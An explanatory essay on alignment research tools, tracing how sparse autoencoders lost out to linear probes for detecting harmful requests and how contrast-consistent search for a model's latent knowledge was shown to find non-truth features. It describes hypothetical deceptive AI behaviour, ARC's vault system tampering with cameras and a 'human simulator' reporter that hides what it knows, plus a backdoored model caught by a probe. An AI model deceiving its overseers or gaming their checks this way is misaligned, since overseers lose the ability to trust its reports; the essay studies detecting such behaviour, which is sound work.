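# Enabling tools that arrived without delivering the progress they were expected to unlock

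## Research directions that wait for a tool

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Researchers sometimes set a direction aside as premature because it needs a tool (a method or capability) that nobody has yet. Sometimes the tool later arrives and the direction still makes little progress. These cases bear on how much weight to give the judgment that a direction is premature when deciding what to work on.

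One case comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) described research directions that could not start until someone dealt with superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so that the concepts overlap. Later that year, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from Anthropic, the AI company where Olah works, presented a possible solution called the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds a model's internal numbers from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Anthropic hoped that SAEs would eventually let people monitor models from the inside, and felt that the next main obstacle was "engineering rather than science". Much of the engineering followed. Then Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability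 team tried to detect harmful requests with SAEs, and found that a linear probe, an older and much simpler kind of classifier, worked better. The team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

### Three claims inside "not yet"

Somebody who waits for a tool on the grounds that "X is missing" relies on three claims:

1. Absence: no existing method does the job of X.
2. Supply: the new tool does the job of X.
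3. Progress: once something does the job of X, the direction advances.

Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true. Suppose a historian wants to date a box of old letters, but the ink has faded, so the work is put off until a laboratory builds a special camera. If the archive next door could already read such ink with an ultraviolet lamp, the absence claim was false and the wait was unnecessary. If the camera picks up the watermarks in the paper but not the ink, the supply claim is false. If the camera makes every word legible but no letter mentions anything that would fix a date, the progress claim is false. The last two cases both leave the historian with a working camera and undated letters, so somebody has to check whether the ink is legible to tell them apart.

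The harmful-request case is harder to sort than the letters, because the explanations Smith and colleagues offered for their result fall under different claims. The SAEs may not have learned the relevant concepts cleanly, or their dictionaries may have lacked some of them; either would be a failure of supply. Or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses. In that case even a perfect dictionary would not make it detectable from a few concepts, and the progress claim was wrong for this task. The dictionary may also represent misleading patterns in the training data as well as it represents the real signal, so that a detector built on it could rely on either. Better dictionaries alone would not fix that. The team guessed that the cause was a mixture of these. The linear probe's near-perfect score is evidence against absence, at least for this task,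 because it shows that a method for reading harmful intent out of a model already existed.

Researchers can sometimes test separately whether a tool supplies what it is supposed to. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a real language model, so applying this result to real models requires an inference.

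The progress claim also blurs the difference between necessary and sufficient conditions. "Not yet, because X is missing" means only that the direction cannot advance without X, but people easily hear that it will advance once X arrives. Olah distinguished the two. He hoped that interpretability might one day support statements such as "a model will never lie", and he thought there might be a path to this if researchers could solve both superposition and scalability, the problem of analysing very large models. On that account, solving superposition was necessary but not sufficient. In its announcement, Anthropic came closer to treating the scientific part as finished, though it wrote of the tool's "potential" and presented results only from a small model.

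If X arrives and the research direction still doesn't advance, X was not sufficient, but it may still be necessary, with another obstacle also in the way. If the direction advances without X, X was not necessary. The linear probe is evidence of this second kind, but only for the narrow task of detecting harmful intent. It doesn't list a model's features, so it has no bearing on Olah's larger ambition, which was to list all of them and so say something about all of the model's behaviour.

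### Arrival and what can follow it

The criterion for a tool's arrival must not already include progress, or no tool could arrive without delivering it. A tool can reasonably be said to have arrived when people outside the group that built it can run it on the kind of system the research direction is about, and it performs its immediate function by some measure. In 2023, Anthropic broke one layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which a human evaluator, working blind, scored as much easier to interpret than the neurons. This was more a demonstration than an arrival, and Anthropic named scaling up as its next challenge. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports outside researchers' tests of ready-made sparse autoencoders for models with eight and nine billion parameters, which meets the criterion. The supply claim remains open, because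 a dictionary can rebuild a model's internal numbers well without its entries matching the concepts that the model uses.

After the tool arrives, there are roughly four possible outcomes. The research direction may progress on the intended task. It may do so late, after the tool is repaired or something else that was missing becomes available. The tool may prove useful for something else. Or it may lead to little progress on anything.

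SAEs helped Smith and colleagues find a fault in their data, although that was not what the team had set out to do. While building their detector, they noticed that one of the dictionary entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless examples included questions and the harmful ones were all instructions, so a detector could have scored well by looking at punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues, however, could find comparable faults with simpler methods.

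A judgment that a tool has produced no progress holds only as of the date it is made, because delayed progress looks the same as none until it arrives. Smith and colleagues wrote that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental problems with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from fixable ones, and they pointed to one fairly small change in training that had already reduced some known flaws.

Someone who searches long enough after the fact will find another use for almost any tool, and may be tempted to report that the wait was worthwhile. It is therefore useful to define a disappointing tool as one that brings no gain over a fair baseline on a task named beforehand.

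The task should be downstream, meaning that a person can state and score it without mentioning interpretability, as with detecting harmful requests. Rebuilding the model's internal numbers accurately doesn't qualify, because a tool can get better at this without helping anyone understand or control a model.

A baseline is the simpler or older method that the new tool has to beat. To make the comparison fair, Kantamneni and colleagues used a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". They imagined a practitioner who has five standard classification methods (the arrows) and a dataset to classify. The practitioner tunes each method, picks the one that does best on a validation set, which is data kept aside for making such choices, and records its score on a separate test set. The researchers then added SAE-based probes to the quiver and repeated the procedure. The change in the test score is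 what the SAEs contribute. If they had instead tried many SAEs and kept the one with the best test score, part of that score would have been due to luck.

The effort put into the baseline matters as much as the procedure. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a companion post from the same project, describes a pattern in which SAEs looked promising at first but lost their advantage once the researchers had worked hard on the baseline. The researchers had wanted the SAEs to do better, which makes their account more credible.

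Smith and colleagues did not regard any single negative result as strong evidence, since the task might have suited SAEs badly. They would have been encouraged if the SAE had fallen just short of the baseline while working in a clearly different way. How much one negative result should lower confidence in a research direction depends on how likely that result would have been if the direction were sound.

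### Activations, directions and linear probes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads it, computes an update and adds the update to it:

new vector = old vector + update from this layer

A network's activations are the intermediate vectors it computes. A vector of *d* numbers is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and in current models *d* runs to thousands. Researchers can record all of these numbers exactly, but it is difficult to say what they mean.

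The obvious approach of looking at one number at a time, such as the output of a single neuron, works poorly. Anthropic described a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) called this mixing of meanings one of the roadblocks to understanding networks, and named superposition as a hypothesised cause.

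Researchers therefore often look at directions instead. A direction in activation space is a fixed list of weights, one for each number in the activation vector. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the products gives a score for how far the activation lies along that direction. Many interpretability methods are based on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and lists counterexamples.

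A linear probe is a direction plus a threshold. It computes

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

where the *h*'s are the activations and the *w*'s the weights, and it answers "yes" if the score exceeds the threshold. An invented example with two dimensions shows how this can succeed where single neurons fail. The weights here are 1 and −1, and the threshold is 0.

| Request | Activations | Score | Verdict |
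|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, training | (3, 2) | 1 | harmful |
| Harmful, training | (5, 4) | 1 | harmful |
| Harmless, training | (2, 3) | −1 | harmless |
| Harmless, training | (4, 5) | −1 | harmless |
| Harmful, new kind | (4, 3) | 1 | harmful |
| Harmful, new kind | (3, 4) | −1 | harmless (wrong) |
| Harmless, new kind | (1, 3) | −2 | harmless |
| Harmless, new kind | (5, 5) | 0 | harmless |

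In the four training requests, the first number is 3 and 5 for the harmful requests and 2 and 4 for the harmless ones, so no cut-off on that number separates the two groups. No cut-off on the second number does either, but the difference between the two numbers separates them completely. One simple way to find the weights is to average each group and subtract the harmless average, (3, 4), from the harmful average, (4, 3), which gives (1, −1). Logistic regression, the more common method, starts with initial weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the errors on the training examples.

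Probes are usually scored by AUC ("area under the curve", also called AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. In the training half of the table, the harmful request scores higher in all four possible pairings of a harmful request with a harmless one, so the AUC is 1. Among the requests of a new kind, it scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A high AUC does not guarantee that a detector is ready for use, because AUC does not depend on the threshold. Adding 10 to every score would leave the AUC unchanged, but a threshold of 0 would then flag everything.

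The bottom half of the table is a small out-of-distribution test, meaning its inputs differ in kind from those used in training. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, trained probes on text in one language and tested them in another, or trained on historical figures and tested on cartoon characters. Such tests matter for safety because people who want harmful help from a model keep finding new ways to disguise the request. The linear probe of Smith and colleagues reached an AUC of about 0.999 on such inputs, which means that it scored the harmful request higher in roughly 999 out of 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless requests.

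A probe's good score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it or even has the concept. Olah gives the example of an image classifier with a layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes but not yet dog heads. A probe trained on that layer will still find a "dog head" direction, because snouts, fur and eyes together predict dog heads. A probe may also score well because it is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers check for this by training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and seeing how much better the first one does.

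A monitor may only need the relevant information to be present in a model's activations. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment on a model trained to misbehave when it met a certain trigger. The experimenters used contrasting pairs of prompts as simple as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" or by "no". They averaged the activations for each side and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction detected the triggered behaviour with an AUC above 0.99.

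All of these probes are supervised, so someone has to choose a property in advance and collect examples labeled with the right answers. An SAE is unsupervised. It is trained only to reconstruct unlabeled activations, each from a few dictionary entries. A person or another model then looks at the inputs that activate an entry and tries to say what the entry stands for. This makes SAEs attractive for finding properties that nobody thought to look for. Unsupervised methods are also attractive when the property is known but labels are unavailable. People can judge whether a request is harmful, but they can't label the truth of statements that no human can check, so an ordinary linear probe for the truth of such statements has nothing to train on.

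## An unsupervised probe for what a model knows, 2021 to 2022

A model may have information that its supervisors cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this problem. Latent knowledge is what a model internally represents as true, whether or not its output reflects this. ARC, which works on alignment theory, wanted a way to train a model to report this knowledge honestly.

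ARC's example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's machinery, which is too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of those actions protect the diamond, but others produce equally good-looking footage by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. If the predictor correctly predicts that a tampered camera will show a diamond, it presumably represents the tampering somewhere internally. People need that information, but the predicted footage doesn't include it.

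An obvious first attempt is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train the reporter on simple situations where they are sure what happened, and hope that it stays honest in complicated ones. ARC described two reporters that might come out of this training:

- The direct translator takes what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
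- The human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and gives that as its answer.

In the simple situations people are right, so both reporters give the same answers and the training data doesn't favour either one. When the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the direct translator reports it, while the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. If the labels contain mistakes, the data favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes and so fits the data better than the direct translator does.

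ARC considered several ways to get better labels. A person could operate the vault herself, try to fool other people, and then label the footage from her own knowledge of what she did. AI assistants could help people understand more. In each case, ARC could still describe a simulator that would pass the training by imitating a better-informed human and then fail on whatever that human did not understand. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which asked for solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), reported that ARC could describe such a failure for every training strategy it had thought of. ARC accepted that these worst cases might never occur in practice, but it wanted a method that would work however training shaped the model.

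One strategy Christiano and colleagues considered was to penalise a reporter for inconsistent answers, such as reporting tampering in one situation but not in a nearly identical one where the tampering was harder to see. They suspected that a dishonest reporter could always find a way to look consistent, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth, but they thought this argument was far from conclusive. Christiano put the chance that the worst-case problem had a solution at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

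### Doing without labels

A year later, Burns, Ye and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Peking University tried an experimental approach. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. The search uses neither labels nor the model's own answers. A model that has learned to predict human text may repeat human errors, so its answers are a poor guide to the truth.

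Collin Burns explained the appeal of working without labels in a companion post that December, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (Burns, 2022). Nobody can check whether a supervised method still works once human labels run out. An unsupervised method never used labels, so it doesn't change at that point, and Burns argued that its success on questions people can check may therefore be evidence about questions they can't. He thought alignment researchers had not seriously considered unsupervised methods because the task seemed impossible. Before the paper, it was not clear to him that anyone could sort true from false better than chance using only unlabeled activations. A label-free method was therefore the awaited tool, and it was at least plausible that nobody had one.

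### How contrast-consistent search works

The method relies on the fact that a clear-cut yes-or-no question has only one correct answer, so the probabilities of "yes" and "no" should add up to 1. Burns and colleagues expected few other properties inside a language model to have this structure.

To build the probe, researchers write out each yes/no question twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one statement in this contrast pair is true, and the researchers don't need to know which. They then run the model on both and record the activations at the last token, by default in the last layer.

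One set of activations comes from text ending in "Yes" and the other from text ending in "No", so the sets differ in wording as well as in truth. To remove the effect of the wording, the researchers compute the average of each set and subtract it from every activation in that set. As an invented example, suppose each activation is a single number, to which a "Yes" ending contributes 10 and a "No" ending −10, while truth contributes 1 and falsehood −1. The "Yes" versions are then 11 for "Are cats mammals?", where yes is right, and 9 for "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", where it is wrong. Subtracting their average of 10 leaves 1 and −1. The "No" versions of the same questions are −11 and −9, and subtracting their average of −10 leaves −1 and 1. Each true statement now has the value 1 and each false one −1.

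The subtraction removes only what a whole group shares. If a "Yes" ending affected some questions more than others, part of its effect would remain. And if yes were the right answer to every question, all the "Yes" versions would be true, so the subtraction would remove the effect of truth as well. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in their datasets, which required knowing the answers already.

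Next, a linear probe scores each normalised activation, and a further function squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1 so that it can serve as a probability. Call the probability that the "Yes" version is true *p*⁺, and the probability that the "No" version is true *p*⁻. Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

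loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first part is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, which would be useless. The second part, the confidence loss, prevents this because it is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0. The confidence loss would not work alone, since a probe could minimize it by giving every statement a probability of 0.

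| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | (0 − 1)² = 1 | 0² = 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |

The researchers trained the probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they averaged *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. The top row of the table gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, which means "yes".

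The bottom row gives 0.15, which means "no", yet its loss is the same. A probe that classifies every true statement as false and every false statement as true therefore has exactly the same loss as one that is always right. CCS sorts statements into two groups but doesn't determine which group is true. For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set. This step uses labels, though only for one binary choice, and it means that no reported accuracy can fall below 50%. They also suggested a way to choose without labels. If two statements are in different groups, one of them is false, so the claim that both are true is also false. The group that CCS puts this claim in is the false group.

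### The first results

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, which included product reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. They mainly compared their probe with each model's zero-shot answers, which the model gives without first seeing worked examples. They calibrated this baseline by shifting the cut-off so that each of the two answers came up half the time, which raised its average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. They also trained an ordinary supervised probe as a ceiling. The averages leave out one of the six models, T0, whose training had included nine of the ten datasets.

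| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Difference | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | −2.2 | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | +2.2 | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | +5.7 | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | +12.7 | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | +1.7 | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | +4.0 | 83.7% |

Without T5, the average gain would fall from four points to just under two. CCS also closed only about a quarter of the gap in accuracy between the model's own answers and the supervised probe. Still, it was surprising that a method with neither labels nor answers to learn from could compete with the model's answers at all, and beating them was not the main goal. The accuracy of CCS varied about half as much as that of the model's answers when the researchers reworded the prompts.

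Two further experiments suggest that the probe was not simply detecting what the model was about to output. In one, the researchers used a version of DeBERTa in a set-up where its outputs should carry little information about the answer. On product reviews, answers taken from the outputs were right 71.6% of the time, while CCS reached 93.7%. In the other, they trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on the rest. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8%, slightly better than when the probe was trained and tested on the same dataset. This is evidence against the probe having learned some quirk of each dataset, such as which label tends to be correct.

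It is less clear how much of the success came from the consistency condition. Burns and colleagues also took the difference between the two activations in each pair and found the direction along which these differences varied most. This much simpler method has no consistency loss, and it averaged 70.1%, only about a point below CCS. They took this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature in these models and therefore easy to find. It could equally mean that most of the success came from the contrast pairs.

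The experiment closest to ARC's problem used misleading prompts. The researchers put a series of absurd answers before each question, including that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, hoping the model would imitate them and answer wrongly while still representing the truth. In UnifiedQA, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model appeared to represent the correct answer even when its output was wrong.

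But this evidence is limited. Most of the other models were hardly affected by the absurd answers, so the test depends on UnifiedQA alone. Correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, which suggests that the odd format may have confused the model rather than led it to imitate falsehoods. The result also depended on which activations the probe used. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which reads the text, and a decoder, which writes the answer. Accuracy was robust with the encoder's activations, but with the decoder's it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the accuracy of the model's own answers.

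None of the models had an incentive to deceive, and Burns and colleagues knew of no existing test for deliberate lying. They also didn't test the probe on questions whose answers people didn't know, because they needed the answers to score it. Burns named the lack of good tests as the current bottleneck in both cases, so the probe arrived before the tests needed to evaluate it on either. Later label-free work has the same difficulty. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, describes a training method that uses no labels. It is competitive with training on human labels in mathematics, common misconceptions and judging helpfulness, but that comparison is possible only because human labels exist for those tasks.

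### From a working probe to a model's beliefs

By the end of 2022, anyone could download the code for CCS and run it on an open language model, where it usually beat a reasonable baseline. The tool had arrived, but it was unclear whether it found latent knowledge. Burns wrote that the paper did not show that existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, or that CCS could tell a model's beliefs apart from what a human would say. He guessed that models at the time represented only something like "what a human would say is true".

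He was interested in a future language model with knowledge far beyond any human's. He thought CCS, as it stood, would probably not find what such a model believed. The method was still unreliable, though he expected ordinary refinement to fix that. Two other problems worried him more.

One concern was that the model might never work out whether a given sentence is true. Its knowledge could be unconnected to language, like the concepts of a game-playing system. Burns answered with a thought experiment in which a model is given a list of extremely hard questions, each followed by its correct answer, and then a new question of the same kind. A good predictor of text should continue with another correct answer if it knows one. Representing whether the text so far has been true would help it do that, much as representing whether a review is positive helps it predict the next sentence. Burns thought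 that if models don't do this by default, prompting or small changes in training could probably make them.

The other worry, a variant of ARC's human simulator, was that CCS might find a human's opinion instead of the model's. A linear probe is far too simple to simulate a person, but a model that predicts human text likely represents what people would say, and the probe could find that representation. It would also be consistent under negation, since someone who would call a statement true would usually call its negation false.

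Burns's response was that a model would consistently represent only a few "truth-like" features, meaning features that behave consistently in the way truth does. Whether a statement is true is useful for predicting text, and so is whether a typical human would believe it. Whether Bill Gates in particular would believe it is rarely useful, so he saw little reason for a model to keep computing that unless the prompt brought him up. The rest of the plan followed from this:

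1. Run a method like CCS to find one truth-like feature, then search again for others that are uncorrelated with those already found, until the list is complete.
2. Assume that the model's own belief is somewhere on the list.
3. Use further unsupervised tests to work out which entry it is.

A short list leaves little work, because each yes/no test can halve the number of candidates. Three tests are enough for eight candidates, and ten are enough for 1,024. Burns usually imagined needing one to three tests, and thought that even needing ten would make little difference.

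Burns also sketched possible tests. If the only candidates are the model's belief and human opinion, researchers could use questions too hard for any human. The feature for human opinion should then be near 50%, reflecting that humans don't know, while the model's belief should be confidently near 0 or 1. A harder case is a model that also represents what a deceptive AI system would say, since that feature could be just as confident. Burns guessed that a deliberate liar has to keep track of when it is lying. If so, it should be easier to predict where the two sets of answers differ from the representations behind the deceptive answers than from those behind the honest ones.

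Burns called all this a rough sketch and expected some of the hypotheses to be wrong. The most important hypothesis is that the list is short. The tests in the last step help only if the search can finish and its results include the model's belief, and neither is likely if a very large number of directions satisfy the loss equally well. Burns supported this hypothesis with an argument about which features are useful to a model, but CCS selects for low loss, not usefulness, and a later proof showed that arbitrary features can satisfy the same loss.

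## Why the probe did not single out knowledge, 2023 to 2026

Burns expected few features inside a language model to be as consistent under negation as truth is, and contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies on this. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (December 2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google proved that the CCS loss does not favour truth. For any yes/no property of a question, a probe can achieve the lowest possible loss by answering according to that property.

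### A loss that any property can satisfy

The proof takes a few lines. Choose any property and write *h* = 1 for the questions that have it and *h* = 0 for those that don't. Now imagine a probe that gives the "Yes" version of each question the probability *p*⁺ = *h* and the "No" version the probability *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. Then

consistency loss = [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = [*h* − *h*]² = 0

confidence loss = [min(*h*, 1 − *h*)]² = 0

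The second line holds because *h* is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers is always 0. The probe's answer is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which is *h*.

As an invented example, let the property be "the question contains a digit".

| Question | Correct answer | Digit? | *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | no (wrong) |
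| Are whales fish? | no | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Is 7 a prime number? | yes | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | no | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes (wrong) |

This probe is right half the time, and reversing all its answers would not help. A probe that answered every question correctly would also have a loss of 0, so the loss gives no reason to prefer the accurate probe.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, but the problem remains. Swapping the two probabilities in each pair, for any selection of questions, reverses those answers without changing the loss. Farquhar and colleagues proved the same conclusion slightly differently, using a corrected form of the loss.

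The proof assumes a probe that can output anything for any question, but CCS uses a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations. Such a probe may be unable to express a property that the model doesn't represent, and even if it could, training might not find it. Both objections are reasonable, and Farquhar and colleagues accepted them. Their theorem refutes the argument that the loss itself leads to knowledge, but experiments are needed to show what CCS learns in practice.

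### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran these experiments on three models, the largest of which was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. They trained CCS 50 times on each task, from different random starting weights. They also tried two simpler label-free methods: principal component analysis (PCA), which Burns and colleagues had tried, and k-means, which sorts the differences within pairs into two clusters.

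In one experiment the model read film reviews, each followed by a statement that the review was positive or negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the end of the others. All the label-free methods classified the reviews well without these words, but accuracy fell to chance (50%) when they were added. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by their last word instead, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. A supervised probe could still classify the reviews, so the information about them had not been lost.

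So a linear probe can express at least one property that has nothing to do with truth, and training can find it. "Banana" appears in both versions of a question, so it should affect both activations equally, yet CCS looks for something that differs between them. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this happens because a model may have a separate direction for a combination of two properties, such as whether the prompt either says "positive" or ends in "Banana", but not both.

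| Last word | "Positive" version | "Negative" version | After subtracting each column's average (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0 | 1 | −0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and −0.5 |

The two versions now have opposite values, as the loss requires, and the last word alone determines which one is positive. Laurito and colleagues cited earlier evidence that models represent such combinations.

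The reply about linear probes is partly right. CCS tends to find the most prominent property in the activations rather than an arbitrary one. When the task was to classify texts by topic, the correct answer was more prominent in Chinchilla's activations than the extra word, and PCA and k-means still did well. The extra word also had less effect on results with T5-FLAN, a model trained to follow instructions. But nobody can know in advance that truth will be the most prominent property in a new dataset.

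Real datasets rarely have stray words at the end of each prompt, so Farquhar and colleagues tried a more natural setup. They told the models that a character, Alice, is an expert on film reviews and that everyone copies her answers, then added a randomly chosen opinion from her to each review. The label-free probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in two of the models, while T5-FLAN needed several.

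This resembles the worry that CCS might find a human's opinion instead of the model's. But Farquhar and colleagues noted that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the one in Alice's opinion. The experiment is good evidence that CCS can find the wrong property, but weaker evidence that that property is somebody's belief.

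Another experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion of the text. The task was to identify the topic of a short text, and half the texts were about companies. Worked examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she is an anti-capitalist and avoids the word. On texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give. They did well on the other topics, so they were not generally inaccurate. But PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer on both kinds of text, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the CCS result on three other models, so the evidence that CCS picks up simulated beliefs is weak.

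The label-free methods are also sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues found that accuracy on Chinchilla rose, for questions that invite common misconceptions, when they added an instruction to take each question literally and avoid myths. Laurito and colleagues found a similar pattern with another dataset and a smaller model, Mistral-7B. CCS accuracy was 66% with a plain prompt, 73% with the instruction, and 76% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor. PCA accuracy rose from 66% to 79%. A supervised probe scored 81% with all three prompts, which suggests that the information was equally available each time and the wording changed only how prominent it was.

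### One truth-like direction or twenty

Burns's plan for ruling out false candidates like Alice's opinion relied on a model having only a few truth-like features. Fabien Roger had already tested this in March 2023, in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He ran CCS, then ran it again while requiring the new direction to be perpendicular to the first, and repeated this 20 times. Accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, the model on which CCS worked best, it fell from 92% with the first direction to 91% with the second. Roger concluded that there were at least 20 good candidates. Because combinations of them were often good candidates too, he thought choosing among them would take at least 20 yes/no tests, compared with the one to three Burns had usually imagined.

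Burns replied that the 20 directions might all sort statements the same way, which would make them equivalent for his purposes. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different planes can separate them. He also pointed out that when Roger removed the single direction running from the average false statement to the average true one, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to chance. This suggested to Burns that there was only one truth-like feature.

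I think Burns's reply works against this particular experiment, because Roger had not shown that his probes gave different answers.

Alice's opinion, however, disagrees with the correct answer on about half the reviews. Farquhar and colleagues also doubted that the list would be short, because features that track superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people help a model predict text from the internet.

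Roger also tested probes with random weights and no training, which helps show how much the consistency condition contributes. They averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets, after the usual choice of which group to call true, so a coin flip is too weak a baseline. Burns answered that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors, and he doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets.

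Roger also measured the loss on questions outside the training set. Giving every statement a probability of 0.4 yields a loss of 0.4² + (0.8 − 1)² = 0.2, and the CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than that. They often classified both versions of a question as true, or both as false, yet their final answers were usually right. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, although PCA ignores consistency. Most of the original success probably came from the contrast pairs and from truth being prominent in those datasets.

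### Choosing the wrong property and failing on new inputs

A probe can also fail when its training statements are labelled true or false. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested CCS and an earlier supervised probe, and found that both failed to generalise "in very basic ways". *Truth is Universal* recounts that classifiers trained on affirmative statements did not generalise to negated ones, so a probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" might fail on "Paris is not in Spain".

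The labels did specify truth here, but the training examples were too narrow. Suppose a model represents whether the names in a sentence belong together. For statements about cities and countries, that property always matches truth when the statement is affirmative and is always the opposite of truth when it is negated. Labelled examples of negated statements would separate the two properties, and results did improve. The classifier in *Truth is Universal* reached 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

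The banana probes failed on the same kind of prompt they were trained on. More prompts of that kind would not have helped, because the loss does not specify which property the researchers want. Broader labels can repair a supervised probe, but they cannot help with questions that nobody can label, which CCS was meant for. Levinstein and Herrmann argued that these methods were unlikely to succeed for conceptual reasons, even if language models have beliefs.

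### Repairs, 2023 to 2025

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove the distractions before training the probe. They averaged the two activations in each contrast pair, which should cancel out anything that differs between the versions, including truth. They then grouped similar averages into clusters, which separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts, and subtracted the averages within each cluster separately. The results below are for Mistral-7B.

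| Distraction | Method | Original | With clusters | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

This is an improvement, but it did not change the sensitivity to prompt wording. Laurito and colleagues state that their method does not separate a model's knowledge from the knowledge of a character it simulates. Clustering can remove only what both versions of a question share. A character's belief about a statement differs between the versions, just as truth does, so clustering cannot remove it.

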